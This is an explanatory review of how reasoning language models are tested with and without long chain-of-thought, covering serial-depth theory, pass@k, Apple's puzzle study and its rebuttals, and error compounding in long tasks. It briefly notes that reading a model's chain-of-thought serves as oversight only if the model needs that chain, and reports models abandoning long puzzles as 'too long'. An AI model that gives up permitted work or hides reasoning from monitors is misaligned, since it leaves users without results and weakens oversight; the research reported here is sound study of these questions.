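# Testing reasoning models with and without long chain-of-thought: what the comparisons show about capability and about measurement

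## What is compared when a model is tested with and without long reasoning

Many language models can answer a question either directly or after writing out a long stretch of working. Researchers run models both ways on puzzles, mathematics, counting, language tasks and games, and compare the scores. Part of the difference often comes from something other than reasoning, such as a limit on how much text the model could write or a test program that could not read the reply. How much researchers can learn about reasoning from a comparison depends on what they kept the same between the two runs.

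### Tokens, traces and hybrid models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It writes one token at a time. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that the model computes each new token from the whole sequence so far, including the tokens it has already written. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change as it writes.

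A chain-of-thought is text in which a model works on a problem before giving its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrated it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a sample question with only its answer, the model replied 27. When the same sample also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. That chain is two lines long, whereas the long chain-of-thought of a current model, also called the reasoning trace, can run to thousands of tokens and contain false starts, checks and corrections.

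A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a reasoning trace before answering. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and training makes the outputs that led to right answers more likely. Markers in the text show where the trace begins and ends, so that software can separate it from the answer and, if the developer wishes, hide it. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, points out that these markers do not improve the reasoning itself.

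A hybrid model is one set of weights that can run with reasoning on or off. In Alibaba's Qwen3, turning reasoning off puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, so the model goes straight to its answer. "Off" therefore means that the separate reasoning trace is missing or empty. *HyperThink* (2026) notes that the answer itself can still contain step-by-step working.

Developers offer several controls over length. A thinking budget sets the maximum number of reasoning tokens, though a model may use far fewer. An effort level (low, medium, high) influences how long the model reasons without fixing the number of tokens. An output cap limits the total length of the reply, usually including both the reasoning and the answer.

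A model's score depends partly on the harness, the program that presents the task, reads the reply and scores it. A chess harness may require moves in one notation. If the model picks a good move but writes it another way, it has made an instruction-following error, and the harness may well record a loss.

### Why written steps add computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many operations can happen in sequence. Some problems, such as squaring a number repeatedly, need a long series of steps that each use the previous result. A model that must answer immediately can run out of layers before it completes them. Writing intermediate results as text removes that limit, because the result of one pass becomes input to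 the next.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed how a chain-of-thought lets a transformer perform more serial steps. The depth of the network limits the number of steps when the model answers directly, and writing T intermediate tokens raises that limit to T. They proved that a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Given T written steps and a modest growth in width, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve.

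Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. Three of them seem to require serial work: composing permutations, repeated squaring, and evaluating a circuit. On these, models without a chain-of-thought needed many layers or failed outright, while models with a chain-of-thought succeeded with quite few layers. The fourth task, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel. A single layer was enough for its simplest case, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

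*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little to a transformer's power if the chain grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input's length. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer with no limit on its chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, by writing the machine's state and memory into its tokens.

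All of this concerns what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. It doesn't show that training finds that setting, or that a given exam question needs more depth than a model has. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound on depth of 11,662 serial operations for a single token at the longest input, which might be enough for a good deal of arithmetic. Only an experiment can show whether the reasoning trace helps on a particular test.

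### From prompts to effort settings

In 2022, researchers elicited chain-of-thought through prompting. Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, and others found that adding "let's think step by step" could be enough. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought without being asked. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model and described the training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A month later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) announced the first hybrid model on the market, which let users turn on extended thinking and set a budget of up to 128,000 tokens. Qwen3 brought a similar switch to models with downloadable weights. By the end of 2025, most new large models reasoned by default, according to the retrospective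 *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*. Since then, many developers have replaced the on/off switch with a range of effort settings. By mid-2026, Raschka counted five or six settings for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and described another model, Inkling, that takes any effort value between 0 and 1.

### Four ways to set up the comparison

The most tightly controlled design is a same-weights comparison, which runs one hybrid model with reasoning on and with reasoning off. Because the weights are identical, any systematic change in score comes from the switch and its effects, above all a much larger number of tokens. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which examines how models judge sources, ran Qwen3 32B and three Claude 4.5 models in this way. The models barely reacted when a source's statistics were impossible. In every model and both modes, the paper's index for such sources stayed within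 0.03 of the index for sources with valid statistics. This is strong evidence that reasoning does not repair this weakness, at least in these models.

Qwen3's developers taught the model to answer without a reasoning trace by fine-tuning it on examples that pair an empty reasoning block with a short answer. The model's score with reasoning turned off therefore depends on how well this training worked, and is not the score it would have reached if it had never been trained to reason.

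DeepSeek's models allow a looser comparison, between two models that share a base. The company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network of 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, then made both the ordinary assistant DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 from it. Comparing V3 with R1 holds the architecture and early training fixed, but not the later training. R1's later training included fine-tuning on thousands of example conversations, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, more fine-tuning that mixed in other material, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

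*DeepSeek-R1* also reports scores for R1-Zero, a model trained only with the reinforcement learning for reasoning. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions. The finished R1 scored 79.8% and 83.3%. So the other training stages added about two points in competition mathematics and 37 in instruction-following. If R1 beats V3 on a test that rejects replies in the wrong form, some of the lead may come from those stages rather than from the reasoning trace.

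The same work also reports R1-Zero's much-quoted rise on the AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. This rise shows the effect of training rather than a comparison with and without reasoning, because DeepSeek's template asked the model for a reasoning process throughout training.

A cross-family comparison compares models from different developers or different lines. It holds little fixed except the test, and sometimes even the limits vary, since providers differ in their effort levels and caps. OpenAI's launch figures for o1 are of this kind, although both models came from one company. With a single answer per problem, o1 scored 74.4% on the AIME and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, OpenAI estimated an Elo rating of 1,673 for o1 and 808 for GPT-4o. (Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the expected score between two players can be calculated from their ratings.) o1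 ran at its highest compute setting, and the announcement does not explain how far the training of the two models overlapped. These figures therefore don't show how much of the large gap on the AIME, 65 points, comes from the reasoning trace, the training or the base model.

The oldest design takes one model and changes the prompt. Wei and colleagues gave PaLM 540B, a Google model, eight sample problems with either just the answers or worked solutions. The worked solutions more than doubled the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On problems that need only one step, they helped little or lowered the score. Models well below 100 billion parameters did not improve, because the reasoning they wrote was fluent but illogical. Both conditions use the same weights, with no special training for either, but the prompts differ in content as well as in what they ask for. The design is now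 awkward to repeat because current models write out steps unasked, so the experimenter has to prevent them from doing so in the condition without reasoning.

### Three questions and an invented example

People use these designs to answer questions that are easy to confuse. One is what reasoning adds to a given set of weights. Only comparing the same model with and without long reasoning addresses that question directly.

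Another question is which system performs better as sold. A comparison across model families is the right way to answer it, provided each model runs at the settings its users would get. A customer choosing between two products does not care whether the better one leads because of its reasoning trace, its base model or its fine-tuning.

A third question is what a model can do without writing any steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask this for a safety reason, because people can oversee a model by reading its chain-of-thought only to the extent that the model needs the chain for hard tasks. To test this, the experimenter has to force an immediate reply, because a model with reasoning switched off may still write its steps in the answer.

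Tokens without content may help a model, so a test without reasoning still leaves open whether to include them. Wei and colleagues had a model replace the steps with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation, and it did about as well as with no steps. This suggests that extra tokens alone helped the models of 2022 little. The later post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics, with no reasoning allowed. The model solved 45% of the problems when it answered immediately and 51% when meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, came before the answer.

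How far the answers to the three questions can diverge is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose two hybrid models score as follows, in per cent, on some test:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 70 |
| Model B | 55 | 65 |

If reasoning adds 30 points to model A's score and 10 to model B's, and B leads by 15 when neither reasons, then A with reasoning beats B without it by 15 points. Someone who compares only those two scores may credit reasoning with 15 points, but that gap is A's 30-point gain minus B's 15-point lead. A leads by 5 when both models reason, while B is the better choice for a customer who needs short, fast answers without reasoning. A published comparison often reports only two of these four scores.

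### Several attempts at one problem

The scores in that table would normally come from one attempt per question. Many comparisons allow more, and then the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Taking k samples once and looking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew a larger number n of samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

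pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them come entirely from the seven wrong answers. That makes 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. (If fewer than k answers are wrong, every group contains a correct one and the value is 1.) It is tempting to take the observed success rate of 0.3 and work out 1 − 0.7⁵ instead. This gives 0.832, and Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

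Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half of the time. At k = 10, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 99.9%. The best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, can also depend on k. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

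Reinforcement learning can push a model towards the first of these profiles. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reasoning training, letting both write out their working. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at large k, by about nine points at k = 128 in one case with a 32-billion-parameter model. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the working behind the base model's rare successes on GSM8K, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The pattern does not appear with every training method, though. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method, with guidance from a teacher on the hardest problems, that raised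 both pass@1 and pass@256. Since pass@1 and pass@k at large k can move in opposite directions, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve.

Yue and colleagues say they do not use pass@k to judge practical utility. A user who receives a hundred answers, one of them right, still has to find the right one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best sample. With 100 samples per problem, their best model solved 77.5% of the programming tasks when they used the unit tests to pick a sample, and 44.5% when they picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability.

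In mathematics without a checker, the gap can be wider. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, raised the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 for a small Llama 3 model on competition problems. The share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the share for which majority voting or a learned scorer chose a correct answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this difference the generation-verification gap, and *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that more samples alone cannot close it. Identifying the right candidate takes another source of information, such as tests, a proof checker or a competent reviewer. Pass@k comes close to usable performance where such a check exists, but is only an upper limit on it elsewhere.

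The method of choosing an answer can also change how large an advance appears. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that o1-preview, the early release of o1, led GPT-4o by 43 points on the AIME. In OpenAI's table, that is the lead when each model's answer is chosen by majority vote among 64 (56.7% against 13.4%). With one answer each, the lead is 35 points.

Repeated sampling offers a way to compare reasoning on and off at equal token counts. On a collection of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 with reasoning, writing 160 million tokens, and 55 without, writing 7.4 million. The tokens used for one answer with reasoning would cover about 21 answers without it. Choosing well among 21 attempts might have made up much of the 16-point gap, but the two scores don't show whether it would. An experimenter can match the conditions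 by allowing more attempts with reasoning off, or by cutting the thinking budget with reasoning on until both use the same number of tokens.

Equal token counts mean equal computation only when both runs use the same model, because a larger model does more arithmetic per token. Brown and colleagues therefore counted arithmetic operations when they compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. With equal computation, the smaller model solved more of the mathematics problems in at least one attempt, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contest problems.

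Two tests can use the same number of tokens but allow different numbers of sequential steps. Twenty-one short answers may contain as many tokens as one long trace, but no answer can build on a result from another. If a problem needs more dependent steps than fit in a short answer, extra attempts only give the model more chances to guess.

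## Apple's puzzle experiment and the objections to it

In June 2025, a team at Apple gave puzzles of increasing size to language models with and without long reasoning, and every model failed beyond a certain size. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) interpreted this as a sign of fundamental limits in reasoning models, and newspapers reported it. Critics replied within days that the test itself had caused much of the failure. Both sides were partly right. Later experiments point to small errors adding up over hundreds of moves, a cause that neither side put first.

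### From mathematics to puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues began with mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, models with and without reasoning reached similar pass@k scores when both could generate the same number of tokens. The reasoning models scored higher on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME.

The researchers offered two explanations for the widening gap. The newer problems may need more elaborate reasoning, in which case the reasoning models' advantage is genuine. Or fewer of them may have leaked into the training data, so that a model without reasoning can no longer rely on memory. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 problems were, if anything, easier, but the models did worse on them. This favours the second explanation, though only weakly, because a problem that is easy for students may still be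 hard for a model.

Puzzles offered a way round this difficulty, because an experimenter can make them larger while keeping the rules the same. The team used four.

In Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to the third peg, and then moving the other disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

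In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat, which cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for larger puzzles. Three pairs need 11 crossings.

The other two puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty square, and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

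The main comparisons were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Only the first pair used the same weights. Each model produced 25 replies for each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per reply. A simulator played through the moves in each reply. One illegal move made the whole reply a failure, but a legal solution passed even if it was longer than necessary. The team filtered out replies that did not follow the requested format, which should have kept most instruction-following errors out of the results.

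### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds scored zero on the largest puzzles, although the reasoning models could solve somewhat larger ones before failing. Both kinds still failed on the hard puzzles when they were allowed more attempts within an equal token budget.

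In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks, and the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. In River Crossing, Claude failed much sooner, with only three pairs and typically by the fourth crossing.

The reasoning traces suggest why thinking could hurt performance on easy puzzles. Claude often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it explored wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. On the hardest puzzles, the traces contained no correct solution.

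As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning traces, but near the point of failure the traces became shorter, even though most were far below the 64,000-token cap. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini, which the team also tested, and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues inferred a limit on how well these models can scale up their reasoning.

The researchers also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, although the researchers had expected the algorithm to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one. The Hanoi result is more informative because the Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, so a model only has to carry it out. The Checker Jumping pseudocode tries possible moves one after another and backtracks from dead ends, which leaves the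 model with a search to do.

### River crossings with no solution

The best-known reply came on 10 June in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. It made three main objections.

The clearest objection concerned River Crossing. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had tested such sizes and counted every reply as a failure. Lawsen was right on this point. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped all sizes with six or more pairs, explaining that these need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle.

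The correction leaves part of the finding intact, because the models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes 11 crossings. Lawsen also wrote that models had scored zero for recognising unsolvable problems, but gave no example of a model recognising one.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, re-ran the river-crossing puzzle in July 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable cases and ran ten trials of each. The model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It succeeded least often and used the most tokens with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

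The puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat should be easier than the one with five pairs and a three-seat boat, because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross together and one pair rows back, repeatedly, until everyone is across. Every actor stays beside their own agent throughout, so no rule is broken. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. No such routine works for five pairs in a three-seat boat, and there are few solutions. After the correction, the two largest sizes left in Apple's River Crossing data are the ones that Gemini found hardest.

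### Replies that stopped early

Lawsen's second objection was that the models could solve large Hanoi puzzles but declined to write out the moves. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Under Apple's scoring, such a reply would count as a failure to reason.

The 64,000-token cap ruled out the largest puzzles. At about ten tokens a move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, which fits under the cap, but 13 disks take about 82,000. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves and about 328,000 tokens, five times the cap. The revised Apple paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks for this reason.

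But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes only 1,300 to 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models had misjudged how many tokens they could use. In an earlier draft, Lawsen had put the limit at about seven disks by wrongly assuming that models write out the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the published comment corrects it.

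The position of the first mistake also counts against the objection. The first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255 in the eight-disk puzzle, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 in the ten-disk puzzle. A model that stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list, but these lists contained errors. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, another 2025 test, found no truncated replies when models had to solve Tower of Hanoi in one go.

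A larger study nevertheless supports part of what Lawsen suspected. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks and used a panel of language models to check the traces for replies that abandoned the puzzle as too long or complex to finish, known informally as "context anxiety". Such replies made up 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of R1's. These were the two main reasoning models in Apple's study. Apple's filter may have removed some of these replies, since a reply without a list of moves did not follow the requested format. That could explain why the two studies describe the same models so differently.

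A model that gives up on a puzzle might not have been able to solve it anyway. Igbinedion and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful traces that showed no context anxiety. On five-disk puzzles, its success rate rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of context anxiety fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but the success rate rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. The model gave up less often on these harder puzzles, but mostly failed in another way instead.

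Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the need for long replies. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight disks or more. Its token use per request also dropped on puzzles it could not solve, although no request required a long reply. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

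The researchers concluded that the failures were partly due to "cognition limitations" and not only to output length. Their experiment rules out the token cap as the main cause at eight disks. It doesn't rule out occasional errors in a long sequence, because all 255 moves still had to be right, however many replies they were spread over.

Lawsen tried another way around the length problem by asking several models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen doesn't report the number of trials and acknowledges that there were too few for a statistically strong result. More importantly, writing the program shows that a model knows the method, not that it can carry out 32,767 moves. The program is a standard textbook exercise a few lines long, and the same lines work for any number of disks. Knowledge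 of the method was not in question, since Apple had also tried supplying it in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues gave a similar reason for not allowing tools: the code for these puzzles is probably in the training data.

### Long solutions and small errors

The third objection was to using the number of moves as a measure of difficulty. Each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, Lawsen argued, so a long solution need not be a hard one. Blocks World has much shorter solutions, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in all cases. Apple's prompt had asked for the minimum sequence, even though the simulator accepted any valid one. (The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence.)

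Apple's data show that the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles, since the same model could make 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi and fail on the fourth move in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues accept this, and suggest that large River Crossing examples may be rare on the web. They use puzzle size mainly to follow a model's behaviour within a single puzzle.

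Within Tower of Hanoi, however, length matters even if every move is easy, because one mistake ruins the solution. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all M moves right with probability p^M. At 99% accuracy per move, a model solves the 31-move puzzle 73% of the time and the 255-move puzzle 8% of the time. The table compares this model with one that makes half as many errors. Both models are hypothetical, and the table's token counts cover only the list of moves.

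| Disks | Moves | Tokens at ten per move | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.5% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% | 97% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Suppose the last column is a model with reasoning on and the one before it the same model with reasoning off. The gap is about 3 points at three disks, 25 at seven and less than 1 at ten. That looks like two of Apple's three ranges, with a clear gain on middling puzzles and failure of both on hard ones. Yet reasoning halves the error rate at every size. The advantage disappears from the scores at ten disks because both models are so close to zero that the test cannot tell them apart. A sharp collapse in the score for whole solutions is therefore weak evidence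 of a sudden change in how the model works. (The losses on easy puzzles need another explanation, such as the wandering that the researchers saw in the traces.)

The real models did not quite fit a constant error rate, which would put the first mistake at about the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. On the hardest Hanoi puzzles, the models without reasoning sometimes made their first mistake later than the reasoning models did.

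Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one version of the compounding argument by running R1 at temperature zero, where it always writes its most probable next token. If random sampling had caused the mistakes, R1 should have done better. It did slightly worse, collapsing at eight disks instead of nine. Random sampling is therefore an unlikely cause, but errors can still build up without it, because a model at temperature zero makes a mistake whenever its most probable token is wrong.

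### Carrying out a known plan

If the models have the method and still fail, the weak point may be execution. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that involves no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then a list of words, and asked for the total. At each step, the model looks up a number and adds it.

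One experiment measured the longest list that a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and three other models handled at most six words when answering immediately, while R1 handled over 100 with its reasoning trace. Among other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

The gap between V3 and R1 is far larger on the addition task than in Apple's Hanoi test, probably in large part because of the form of the answer. A Hanoi solution is itself a list of steps, so a model without a reasoning trace still writes out plenty of working. The answer to the addition task is one number, so an immediate reply contains no working. V3 and the other models without reasoning training did much better when they could write out their steps in an ordinary chain-of-thought. A large part of the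 gap therefore comes from whether the model writes out any working, and R1's additional training may account for some of the rest.

Sinha and colleagues also use the compounding formula in reverse. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s is roughly

H = ln s / ln p

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long, but it would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions.

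The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but in the researchers' experiments it fell. Models without reasoning received one word per turn and kept a running total, and their accuracy per turn declined as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made later, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models showed it too.

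Qwen3 models with thinking enabled showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in its context, or that removing old reasoning traces between turns may let the model start each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, part of the benefit comes from how the software manages the conversation, and a model might get that part without long reasoning.

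Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, returned to Tower of Hanoi with ten disks throughout. They varied the length of the answer by asking for the first few moves, the first few dozen, and so on. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not fit, and gave the model a rule for choosing which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1, whose position from the right gives the disk's rank by size, starting from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves.

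Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 all became less accurate as the number of moves grew, as in Apple's study, even though they did not have to find a solution. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to slight imprecision in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, which accumulates over a long text until the model produces a wrong token. The p^M formula fitted their results badly because the errors are not independent, but a formula with two adjustable parameters fitted well.

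The formula's good fit does not establish the mechanism, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers prescribed a method. Still, the Hanoi result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail because large puzzles require a kind of reasoning they lack. *LEAD* (2026) could narrow the cause further. It gives the model the best strategy and has it write both the move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a good one followed by a mistake in recording the position.

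### Newer models on the same puzzles

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and o3-mini all date from early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are now mainly of historical interest. Some of the ways models fail have also changed. In tests by Igbinedion and colleagues, abandoning the puzzle accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7's failures but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the newer model's failures were genuine attempts that went wrong.

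Programs built around language models have gone much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system for eliminating errors in very long tasks, and tests it on Tower of Hanoi, where 20 disks need just over a million moves. Under the p^M formula, even a 50% chance of completing that many moves perfectly requires an error rate of at most about one in 1.5 million moves. A system that achieves this shows that long execution is possible with language models, but the surrounding program is partly responsible for the result.

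In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each arranged in levels of difficulty. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. At the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable at every level, while the other models frequently collapsed from the second level on. No model was best at everything, as GPT-5 Pro led on logic problems but only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube.

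The study by Utsho and colleagues shares one weakness with the original. They recorded a "collapse" whenever a model failed to produce a complete, readable solution within its token budget, and they did not raise the budget for harder levels. GPT-5 Pro's collapse in Tower of Hanoi could therefore mean that it lost track of the solution, made a formatting error or ran out of tokens. They also ran the models only in their reasoning modes. The comparison shows that the point of failure has moved since early 2025, but it can't separate the effect of better reasoning traces from that of better underlying models.

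## Skipping the reasoning and sampling many answers

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, April 2025) tested a reasoning model that was made to skip its reasoning trace. The model did worse on most tests with a single attempt but caught up over many attempts. That same month, Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtake their reinforcement-trained versions when given many attempts. Both results depend on pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, and both are easy to overinterpret.

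### A reasoning block with one sentence in it

The main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by distillation, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that R1 had written. Ma and colleagues started the model's reply themselves with the marker that opens the reasoning block, the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and the marker that closes the block, then let the model continue. Because the reasoning already appears finished, the model goes straight to its written solution. The method, which they call NoThinking, needs no training. *AdaptThink* (2025) later simplified it by leaving the block empty.

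The name is misleading, because the solution that follows is itself a short chain-of-thought. One of the paper's examples, from the 2024 AIME, gives two numbers x and y, both greater than 1, with log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10, and asks for xy. With reasoning on, the reply took 6,099 tokens. The right answer, 25, appeared fairly early in the trace, followed by doubts about it and a long numerical search before the trace returned to 25. The problem can be solved in a few lines. The two equations simplify to x·log_x(y) = 10 and 4y·log_y(x) = 10, and because the two logarithms are reciprocals, multiplying the equations gives 4xy = 100. A model that finds this step can fit it in an ordinary written solution. So the experiment compares long working with short working, and doesn't show how the model would do with none.

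### Results with and without a token limit

The team used seven benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the easier AMC 2023, the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, the programming test LiveCodeBench, and two sets of theorems to prove in the formal language Lean, MiniF2F and ProofNet.

With no limit on length, NoThinking matched full reasoning on the two theorem sets at every k from 1 to 32, using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. Ma and colleagues leave the reason open, but it may help that a formal proof, like a Tower of Hanoi solution, already contains much of the working. On the other five benchmarks, NoThinking was behind at k = 1, but the gap narrowed as k grew and had closed by the largest k (64 for the three small competitions and 16 for the other two). Across all seven benchmarks, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens.

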